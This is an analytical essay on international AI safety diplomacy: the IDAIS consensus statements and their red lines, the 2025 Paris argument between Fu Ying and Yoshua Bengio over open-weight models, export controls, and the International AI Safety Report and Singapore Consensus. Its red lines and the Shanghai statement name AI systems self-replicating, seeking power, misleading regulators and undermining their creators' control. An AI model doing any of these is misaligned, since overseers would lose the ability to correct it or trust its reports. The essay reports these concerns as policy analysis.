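The Oxford signatories asked for mandatory registration of models above a certain capability, independent audits, monitoring of large data centers, and immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line. They also wanted leading developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the text in English and Chinese. In the English version, developers should show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will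 not cross the red lines. The Chinese version is stronger, since developers must prove this to obtain the regulators' approval, which amounts to a licence.

In Beijing the participants said what the red lines should be. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
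2. act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
3. substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
4. be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
5. be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

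The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, said there was "remarkable agreement" on these lines, Silicon UK reported. But the list depends on the words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently", and someone has to turn each into a number or a test. The experts at Geneva in 1958 had the same problem with their threshold for underground nuclear tests. The Beijing signatories did ask for methods to make the lines measurable. Engineers can measure how much a model helps a novice design a pathogen, but choosing how much help is too much is partly a political decision.

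The Venice participants worked on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A developer whose model exceeded a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories also wanted research into how governments could verify claims made by developers and eventually by other governments, including claims about large training runs. They mentioned independent audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips.

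Some of the Venice wording seems to have been unsettled. The text Gardels published for the co-hosting Berggruen Institute, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, sets a target of a third of all AI research and development funding for safety. The version above has only "a significant fraction".

The Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that others can verify are being observed, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, whose head signed the statement, notes in its *Special Edition* that much of this repeats earlier texts, but that those texts mostly placed the danger in the future.

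The London statement is instead about AI-enabled attacks. The signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, test models before release, delay release where necessary and restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in both languages. The statement does not mention red lines or ways for one state to verify another's claims. At all five meetings the signatories wanted tests of the most capable models. The earlier statements also put the burden on developers to show that a powerful system is safe, but the London statement does not.

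### What they left out

The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London texts do not discuss export controls, which countries may buy advanced chips, autonomous weapons, or the use of AI by armed forces. The organizers' summary of the Shanghai statement does not mention these subjects either. Of the four texts, only Venice mentions chips, as a means of verification.

The signatories were willing to discuss trade restrictions in principle. In Beijing they wrote that access to global markets should depend on whether a country's regulations meet global standards, "as determined by an international audit". In Venice they repeated the idea as a possible penalty. The proposal is far-reaching, because outsiders would judge a country's laws and other countries could close their markets to it. But it concerns future restrictions run by an international body, and the signatories did not give an opinion on the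 restrictions the United States already had in force.

The first two statements come closest to mentioning development rights. In Oxford the signatories mentioned "capacity building" and letting humanity share in the benefits of AI. In Beijing they wanted to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading while "ensuring broad access to the benefits". An American official could cite the first half of that sentence to defend chip controls, and a Chinese official could cite the second half to oppose them. A state could also receive the benefits of AI without having the right to build it. In the same month as the Oxford meeting, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *全球人工智能治理倡议* (the Global AI Governance Initiative), asked states to respect each other's sovereignty when supplying AI products and urged major powers to be cautious about military uses. The text of the initiative carried by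 Secrss, a Chinese security website, also claims an equal right for every state, large or small, to develop and use AI, which the Oxford statement does not mention.

The London text addresses unequal capability indirectly. The signatories noted that defences are unevenly spread across countries, and they wanted developers to give "validated defenders" early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. They did not say who would validate the defenders. If the best such model is American, somebody has to decide whether a Chinese bank or a Kenyan ministry may use it to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do.

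The London signatories treated open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, in a similar way. They wrote that delays matter most for these models because release is irreversible, and they recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, publicly disagreed with Bengio about open-weight models in Paris in February 2025, and both signed the Shanghai statement five months later.

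None of the four texts lists subjects on which the participants disagreed or which they chose not to discuss. The Beijing signatories called their red lines non-exhaustive, and the London signatories called their measures necessary but not sufficient. Both groups warned that more work remains, but they did not tell readers that a political dispute had been left out.

Some signatories do care about the missing subjects. Bengio, Russell and the former Irish president Mary Robinson also signed a declaration by The Elders, a group of former leaders, objecting that armed forces are putting commercial AI into weapons too early. So did Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed three of the IDAIS statements. The Safe AI Forum's own research agenda, according to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, includes coordination between the United States and China and the effect of advanced AI on geopolitics.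 The IDAIS statements therefore seem to have been deliberately limited to what this particular group could sign.

### The Venice sentence on competition

The clearest acknowledgment of the rivalry is in the Venice statement, whose signatories asked states to make AI safety an area of academic and technical cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". They set the disagreement aside openly and did not claim that safety research would end the competition. They did this in the published text, which the 2023 guide had not suggested.

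The sentence is limited even as an acknowledgment. It sets out what states should separate but doesn't identify what the participants themselves had avoided. Readers can't tell from it whether anyone in Venice raised chip exports, although it does mention that the United States and China are competing.

It also assumes that safety can be separated from capability. That is reasonable for some research, such as how to detect that a model is deceiving its users. It is much less reasonable for several measures proposed in the same statement, which would affect competition between states even though the signatories asked for safety to be kept separate from it. A government that could verify a rival's large training runs would learn how advanced the rival's AI was, and one that could close its markets to countries with inadequate safety rules would gain an economic weapon.

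The Venice signatories offered a partial answer in their last sentence, writing that trusted methods of verification have allowed states to make specific agreements before despite geopolitical tension. Arms control treaties support this claim. But the rivals who made those treaties negotiated about the competition itself, with verification as one of the terms. The precedent is therefore a better argument for including the competition in the talks than for excluding it.

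Many people will have read only summaries, which tend to omit the acknowledgment. The organizers' English summary reports the call for a cooperative area but leaves out the words about competition. The opening summary in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) does the same, although the article later mentions geopolitical tension.

The other statements differ in how they treat the rivalry. In Oxford the signatories asked governments to "rein in reckless competition", which might mean competition between companies, states or both. In London they named the United States and China, but only to say that the two have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

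### Who signed

The organizers present the series as a meeting of leading scientists, and Gardels calls the participants "disinterested scientists" whose knowledge gives them moral weight. The signatories of the first four meetings are a more mixed group, according to the lists IDAIS publishes, which give a role for most names. The table sorts them by main role. A few people, such as professors who also run institutes, could go in more than one row.

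| Main role | Oxford | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers, including company researchers and doctoral students | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Scholars of law, policy, international relations or philosophy | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Heads of companies and AI institutes, and investors | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Current and former officials, and staff of state, intergovernmental or standards bodies | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
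| Staff of non-profits, including the organizers | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| No role given | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |

The number of technical researchers hardly changed while the lists of signatories grew, so their share fell from 63 percent in Oxford to 41 percent in Shanghai. (FAR.AI's list for Venice has two more computer scientists, which would raise the share there from 42 to 45 percent.) The other signatories include a former justice of the California Supreme Court, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Robinson. The organizers list no title for Fu Ying, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

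Two of the Shanghai signatories work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy that advises on policy, sets standards and evaluates AI systems. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the meeting and employs two other signatories, is also government-backed, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Some Chinese and some Western signatories have commercial ties. A researcher at the American company Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI signed in Shanghai.

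A diplomat and a company head also signed, which weakens the claim that the signatories agree because they are scientists. Merton's norms might explain why Yao and Bengio accept the same evidence about deceptive models, but they cannot explain why the other two signed. Much of what they all signed also falls outside science. Machine learning researchers cannot determine from their expertise whether a third is the right share of a research budget or whether trade penalties would make a country regulate AI better.

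The same names are better evidence about politics. If staff of a Chinese state academy sign a call for verifiable red lines, their superiors probably find the idea tolerable. A professor's signature alone would not support that inference. When the head of Zhipu signed a call for governments to register models above certain thresholds, that was a small concession because the company might have to comply, although signing has little effect on the company until a regulator acts. But people in such positions have more to lose from endorsing an unwelcome statement, so a text that suits all of them is likely to leave out whatever their governments are fighting about.

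### Why London was about non-state actors

London's subject arguably reflects a real shared interest. Criminals who can shut down hospitals or a power grid threaten both countries, and neither government gains if a terrorist can design a pathogen. The signatories had already warned in Oxford that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons, and China's 2023 initiative had called on states to prevent misuse by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs.

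Officials on both sides said similar things soon after the meeting. In June 2026 a body representing the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. A month later WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from China's main AI conference, described advanced AI as a potential threat to critical infrastructure. But Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) observed in June that experts were split on the scale of the threat. The prediction is nonetheless specific enough to check in April 2027.

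The participants may instead have chosen this subject because it leaves out the rivalry between their states. The signatories wrote that the dangerous capabilities had so far been concentrated in states, but discussed only what happens when others get them. States use them too. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio illustrated the danger with cyberattacks in late 2025 in which an allegedly Chinese state-sponsored group used an American company's AI coding tool. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks had covered every AI system, whoever ran it. A government that accepted it would have had to give up some of its own weapons, a requirement the London text does not include.

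The English and Chinese versions define non-state actors differently. The English footnote includes "individuals, criminal groups, and other non-governmental entities", while the Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorization. A private gang that hacks for a government seems to fall under the English definition, but it falls outside the Chinese one because it has authorization. American and Chinese officials often argue about such groups, so the difference can hide a disagreement even if it is an accident of translation. It may be an accident, because the two versions also differ on what is at stake, and nobody could have had a political reason for that. The English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

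A country could do most of what the London signatories requested on its own. Each leading AI power would build its own capacity to test models. The Chinese text describes this capacity as *zizhu*, a word for "independent" that Chinese officials also use for technological self-reliance. Of the six priorities on cyberattacks, only sharing information about threats clearly requires governments to deal with each other.

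Both readings are probably right. The threat is real, and describing it this way also made it easiest for people from both countries to sign. The difference would start to matter when governments share information. When an American agency passes on the technical traces of an attack, it often does not yet know who was behind it. Both governments gain from the exchange if the traces lead to a criminal, but if they lead to a group working for one of the governments, that government has a reason to stop cooperating, and the London text has no rule for that case.

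### What governments did with the statements

The strongest claim of influence comes from Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the founders, who said in 2024 that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference in making policy. Zhang did not name a policy, and the organizers published the remark in their own announcement. Smaller signs of attention include a citation of the Oxford statement in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

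The most plausible case of uptake is at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, which sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception. An accompanying report gives the results of testing 18 leading models against these red lines and indicators. The framework's terms and several of its dangers match those in the Beijing and Venice statements, and two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement. However, the Venice statement acknowledges that Western developers were already using similar thresholds, so the laboratory could have taken the idea from them. The framework is also not a law, even if the state funds the laboratory.

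China has also built the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that the Venice signatories wanted states to support. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for the country's governance of advanced AI. An official confirmed in July 2025 that the association's founders had government support. That month CAICT also released new voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, with 22 signatories, up from 17. The new version commits companies to preventing risks in "frontier fields" without defining the term, and it drops the earlier version's references to specific technologies. The scientists' red lines may have influenced it, but it is much less precise than they are.

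Chinese leaders have used language similar to that of the IDAIS statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warning in 2025 about "reckless competition among countries", and President Xi Jinping calling in 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". But both phrases are common enough that a speechwriter could have found them in many places, and neither leader gave up a position by using them.

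Futurism, a technology news site, found the Venice text vague about the risks. Its opening paragraphs are vague, but the signatories referred readers to the Beijing red lines, which are more specific. A more serious doubt applies to any agreement in this field. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that international efforts will have limited effect while the main AI cyber powers are unwilling to accept meaningful constraints on their own capabilities. The Venice signatories would reply that good verification can make states more willing to accept them. That may be true, but the signatories had no mandate to find out what either government would accept in return.

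In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting two years earlier, and the London signatories had asked for shared information about threats. No public evidence connects these requests to the proposal, and both governments had their own reasons to want such a system. To make it work, officials will have to settle what each side should report when its own hackers caused the incident, which the scientists in London did not settle.

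## The 2025 Paris exchange over open-weight models

On 10 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio argued publicly about whether developers should publish their models. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists both as signatories of the 2024 Beijing and Venice statements. The Beijing red lines apply to open and closed models alike, so the two already agreed that no model should, for example, substantially help people design biological weapons. But the statement left open whether developers should publish the many capable models that cross no red line.

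The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization founded by the former British prime minister, hosted the event. An attendee wrote in the University of York's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* that they had never been among so many current and former ministers. Fu, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, was now an academic at Tsinghua. Bengio had just led the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks by 96 experts. Neither held government office at the time, though Fu had spoken for the Chinese government for many years.

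### Two accounts of the panel

The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* describes heated exchanges between Fu and Bengio. Fu thanked Bengio for a "very, very long" document and admitted she had not finished the Chinese translation, which ran to about 400 pages. She argued that building AI on open-source foundations was the most effective way to prevent harm, because more people could find and fix problems. She also said the secrecy of the technology giants made people nervous. Bengio replied that openness also lets criminals misuse the technology. But he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek, the Chinese assistant that had attracted wide attention a few weeks earlier, than in OpenAI's closed ChatGPT.

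Fu's own version, Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), came out five days later from her university's Center for International Security and Strategy. It omits her jokes about the report, says the report "received much attention in China", and quotes one of its sentences with approval. AI for Good, a programme of the UN's telecommunications agency, also recorded Fu's verdict on the report as "TL:DR" (too long, didn't read), and noted that the report examines open weights at length. The Chinese text, Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), calls the discussion serious but not without humour, a phrase missing from the English.

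Three other differences affect how one reads the argument:

- In her own version Fu says that openness is useful "despite its risks". The BBC does not report this concession.
- The BBC has Fu regretting the tension between the United States and China. In her own version she blames American efforts to block China's technological progress. Her text also draws on a speech at a closed-door dinner, so she may not have said this to Bengio on the panel.
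- In Chinese, Fu limits her case for openness to *xianjieduan*, "the present stage". The English version drops the limit.

Fu also explained why China had set up a network instead of a safety institute. The network's Chinese name and the BBC's version both put "development" before "safety", while Tsinghua's English text reverses the order.

In *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, Zhao called the panel closed-door, but the speakers' remarks soon reached the press. The speakers had none of the protection that Kelman's ground rules give people who want to think aloud.

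### What each of them conceded

Even so, each of them granted part of the other's factual point, as one would expect from Merton's norms. Bengio judged a Chinese product easier to check than an American one. Fu admitted that openness has risks, although Chinese companies had largely bet on it. She admitted this again in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), where she complains at length about American policy. Her account of the exchange includes Bengio's objection as well as his concession, whereas an official spokesperson would probably have reported only the concession.

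Both could make these concessions without changing position, however, because they were talking about different dangers. Fu meant flaws in the model, which outsiders can find more easily if they can run and probe it. Bengio meant harm that people do with a model that works as intended. A model can be both easy to inspect and easy to misuse, so both points can be true. To disagree about the same thing, they would have had to compare the harm that outsiders prevent by finding flaws with the harm that attackers do because they have the model. Neither account mentions such a comparison.

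The word "open-source", which both accounts use, also makes Fu's argument look stronger than it is. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary open-source software, the maintainers publish a correction and careful users install it. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Inspection therefore does more to help honest users than to hinder attackers, who can keep the old version because of its flaw or retrain the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

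### What the evidence since then suggests

Events in 2025 and 2026 have supported parts of both arguments. The hackers whom Bengio later cited as a warning used a closed American coding tool, so keeping the weights secret did not stop them from using the model. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for such customers and cut them off, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

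Closed models can also leak some of their abilities. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts at distillation, or training one model on another's answers, in October 2026. To the extent that distillation works, keeping weights secret slows a company's rivals but doesn't stop them.

Anthropic's Mythos model is better evidence for Bengio. In April 2026 Anthropic gave this model, which is unusually good at hacking, only to selected partners, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. A developer who publishes weights gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day. The head start may be short, though. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI drew attention with Kimi K3, an open model that the news site Axios called about as good as American technology, as Zhang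 (2026) reported in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. (Axios was comparing the models in general, not their skill at hacking.)

Chinese and Western scientists moved some way toward Bengio's view in the London statement of April 2026, which warned that releasing an open-weight model is irreversible. The evidence supports a narrower answer than either speaker gave in Paris. Openness helps outsiders check a model, but when a model has a new and dangerous ability, defenders are better off if they get the model first. This judgment rests on a handful of cases, none of which measures how much harm openness prevented.

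### Who gains and who is shut out

When she made the point about flaws, Fu also said that openness fits the Chinese belief in developing AI to benefit people. That claim concerns who should have the technology, which no security test can address. Several members of her delegation discussed this subject with the press two days after the panel.

China Daily (2025) summarized the conversation, which also covered Ukraine, tariffs and the South China Sea. Wu Shicun, who heads a research centre on maritime affairs, compared AI to cars and aeroplanes, which the United States could not have stopped other countries from using. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua complained that Chinese companies had lost business in Southeast Asia because of the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. The economist Yao Yang said that China would have to work on its own if it could not buy advanced chips. Fu said that AI should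 not serve hegemony. Nobody in the newspaper's summary mentioned whether open models are safer.

Free models benefit both users who cannot afford American ones and the Chinese companies that want those users. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in April that China's open models had passed 10 billion downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer can account for many, but the report suggests that Chinese officials are proud of the total.

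American chip controls probably strengthen this interest. A company short of chips has trouble serving foreign customers from its own data centers, but if it publishes the weights, those customers can run the model on their own machines. Moonshot said demand for Kimi K3 was pushing its chips to the limit, according to a headline linked in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). If Washington lifted the controls, Chinese companies would have one less reason to publish weights, although the evidence about flaws and attackers would be the same.

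Closed models raise the opposite question of who decides which users get access. Anthropic and OpenAI at first chose who could use their most powerful models. By July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies got access, according to two people who spoke to CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

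Even the factual question is different for anyone left off such a list. An American bank can ask whether an open model is safer than a closed one. A bank in Jakarta that cannot get the closed model has to compare using the open model with having no model at all, while attackers may have the open one anyway. Two honest researchers with different users in mind could therefore reach different conclusions from the same data.

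### How the two governments moved

Fu's "present stage" did not last long. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the Chinese documents, the draft restricts a model that meets any one of three criteria:

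- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

What a company may do with such a model depends on how it reaches foreign users.

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the model controls |
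| Already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Licence needed, but eligible for automatic approval |
| Running a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence needed, with easier terms for a company's own overseas cloud |
| Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Banned |

The exemption for published technology protects models already released. New releases would depend on a licence, which the government could stop granting automatically. Companies also have to register exports of listed technologies while the draft is pending. According to a state-media account in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, for open release and for licensing abroad.

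AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry gave misuse as one reason for the controls and mentioned AI systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, which is close to what Bengio said in Paris. The draft also controls the transfer of the model itself but not access through a company's own service, the reverse of Fu's view that closed models are the greater worry. But the ministry was not simply persuaded by the safety argument, since a place in the world's top ten measures how competitive a model is, not how dangerous. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country.

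American policy has moved against Chinese open models while leaving room for American ones. After Kimi K3 appeared, officials considered procurement restrictions and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Prior (2026) reported in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI* that 25 technology companies had called for an American ecosystem of open models. In August the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch noted in *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) that the US AI safety review did not cover open-weight models.

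According to Zhou, by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation. On 19 October, the Department of Homeland Security made public an order from late July that bars DeepSeek from federal agencies (TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*). Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the order as covering Chinese AI companies in general and accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security. The ministry had cited national security for its own draft five days earlier. Trivium China, a research firm, had observed in July that Beijing was limiting the spread of Chinese models abroad while Washington was limiting their spread in the United States.

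### Would an answer end the dispute?

Both governments treat equally capable models differently depending on who made them, so the balance between attackers and defenders isn't driving their policy. If researchers proved that openness helps defenders more, the United States would still have reasons not to run its agencies on a rival's model, and China would still want to keep its best technology from competitors. If they proved the opposite, Fu would lose her safety argument, but people shut out by American companies or officials would still want models they could download. Bengio's argument would also count against American open models, and the 25 companies would object.

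The public argument about flaws partly stands in for another dispute, although it began as a real disagreement and both speakers treated it as one. The factual part is still worth settling. If tests showed how much a particular model helps an attacker and how long defenders need to prepare, both governments could use the results to decide when to hold back a release. But they would first have to agree on which country's banks and hospitals count as defenders.

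## The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

The first International AI Safety Report, which Fu Ying called too long in Paris, was an attempt to give governments a shared account of what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. The related Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists problems that scientists from many countries, including the United States and China, want researchers to work on. Both documents limit their subject in order to reach agreement, and they state those limits more clearly than the statements signed at the International Dialogues do. The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and the Singapore Consensus excludes policy research.

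### Who controls the wording of the Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit agreed to support a scientific report, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. The British AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, provides the staff. It will do so until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home, according to the UK government (2025). An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

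The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report:

- Each country that attended the summit nominates a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, as does the United Nations. (The European Union and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also have seats.)
- The chair appoints the writers and decides the scope and the final wording.
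- The panel meets at least twice and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides.
- A member who still disagrees with the near-final text may have the dissent printed in a footnote or an appendix.
- The writers must state where experts agree, and where and why they do not.
- The reports stay neutral on policy and recommend none.

Governments can therefore comment but have no veto. Their nominees include officials as well as scientists. China chose Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has also signed statements of the International Dialogues. For the first edition, the United States chose Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, which administers the controls on chip exports. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition, nevertheless use "independent" loosely when they count the governments' nominees among their "independent experts".

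The rule on policy resembles James Fisk's suggestion at Geneva in 1958 to describe three monitoring networks and let governments choose. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) left it to policymakers to balance the opportunities of AI against its risks. It also acknowledged that a scientific consensus on those risks was "still being forged", so in many cases it did not offer confident views.

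### The missing American nominee

The January 2025 edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), names every panel member, including the American and the Chinese one. In July 2025 the UK government still listed an American nominee, Abby Warren, who was from the Commerce Department like the American named in January. In November, Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) still put the number of countries at 30. The 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), lists only the countries and organizations that nominated someone. The list includes China but not the United States. The report's abstract puts the number of countries at 29.

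A reader could easily miss that a government had left, because neither the front matter nor the executive summary mentions it. The summary refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". This is correct, since 29 countries and three organizations make 32, but the phrase would also have fitted the 2025 panel.

When the second edition came out, Bengio said the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final one. The reason is unclear. Washington may have objected to something in the text, or to international agreements in general, since it was leaving other international bodies at the time. The missing name doesn't show readers what the objection was, whereas under the rules for the first report, an American nominee who disliked a passage could have asked for a footnote stating the objection.

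American scientists stayed involved. Nine of the 2026 writers worked at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. The Chinese government kept its seat on the panel, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang served as senior advisers, but only one writer, Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing-based Concordia AI, came from a Chinese organization. No Chinese company reviewed the text, although Zhipu had reviewed the first edition. The American government's absence probably matters more for the report's influence, because panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries and the United States no longer has one.

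### How the Singapore Consensus chooses its priorities

Singapore's government organized the two conferences behind the Consensus. The first, on 26 April 2025, drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The second, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew more than 100 from 13 countries and led to a revised text in July. Everyone speaks in an individual capacity, but because officials also attend, the conferences are closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II.

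A planning committee of eight academics, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Tsinghua professors, wrote the first draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* before the conference met (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). They took proposals from the Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of the British institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the draft several times to bring out points of broad agreement. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the text in much the same way for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

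Neither edition describes a vote or a ranking. A procedure without either is good at finding topics that nobody strongly opposes, but it cannot show how many participants would have ranked a given topic first. The 2026 contributors concede in their conclusion that "Not all contributors agree on how to best *prioritize* the research objectives", which is a large qualification for a consensus on priorities.

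China's part in the drafting grew between the two editions. Two of the eight planners in 2025 worked for Chinese organizations, as did five of the fourteen steering committee members and one of the three lead writers in 2026. The first conference included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but none from the large Chinese technology companies. The second included people from the American laboratories as well as from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, which has been on the American trade blacklist since 2019. Two contributors came from CAICT, the Chinese state academy whose staff signed the Shanghai statement. Neither list of contributors includes anyone from the American federal government.

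### The test for cooperation

The most useful idea in the Consensus is a test for what rivals can do together. Song and colleagues call research an "area of mutual interest" if developers would benefit from sharing it widely. Their example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. Similarly, a company that discovers a new system could help criminals everywhere has a reason to warn its competitors so they can prepare. But a method for drawing even more dangerous abilities out of a model may be too sensitive to share, even though it is also safety research.

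The 2026 definition is slightly different and covers research on which developers have "minimal downside risks" in collaborating. This is easier to satisfy than the first version, because each party only has to lose little from sharing rather than gain from it.

Some of the 2026 examples would pass either version. Filters that keep instructions for biological weapons out of a model's training data are easy to share, and no developer benefits from training on that material. Shared incident reporting resembles the way aircraft manufacturers pool accident data.

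Hardware-enabled mechanisms are a harder case. These are tools built into chips that produce a trustworthy record of who is running what, where and how much. The Singapore Consensus classifies them as an area of mutual interest because they could allow countries to verify each other's commitments without exposing company secrets. But a chip that can prove its location can also reveal that someone smuggled it past American export controls. How much China would lose by accepting such chips depends on whether the controls stay in place, which the test does not cover.

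The test has this gap because it was designed around competing companies. Both editions justify the test with the claim that "no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur" or when malicious actors gain new means of doing harm. This is plausible for two aircraft manufacturers, since a crash involving one company's plane also frightens the other's passengers, but less plausible for governments that employ hackers and may benefit when a rival's systems fail.

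### What changed and what went missing

| | Safety Report 2025 | Safety Report 2026 | Singapore 2025 | Singapore 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 30 nominated panel members | 29 nominated panel members | 11 at the conference | 13 at the conference |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI, including effects on inequality and the environment | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities | Technical research on assessing, building and controlling AI | The same, with a fourth area on society's resilience and a companion report on AI agents |
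| Open-weight models | A chapter under risks | A chapter under risk management | Part of the section on robustness | A section of their own |

The second edition of the Safety Report is much narrower than the first, with eight chapters on particular risks instead of thirteen. Bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research no longer have chapters, while risks to human autonomy have gained one. Bengio explains in the foreword that, after consultation, the writers decided to concentrate on subjects where the evidence is most uncertain and leave broader effects to others, including the UN's new scientific panel.

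This is a reasonable choice, and the writers announced it. But the footnote that compares the two editions mentions bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as subjects that the first edition also covered. It leaves out market concentration and the research divide, the two that deal most directly with who holds power over AI. (The list begins with "such as", so it does not pretend to be complete.)

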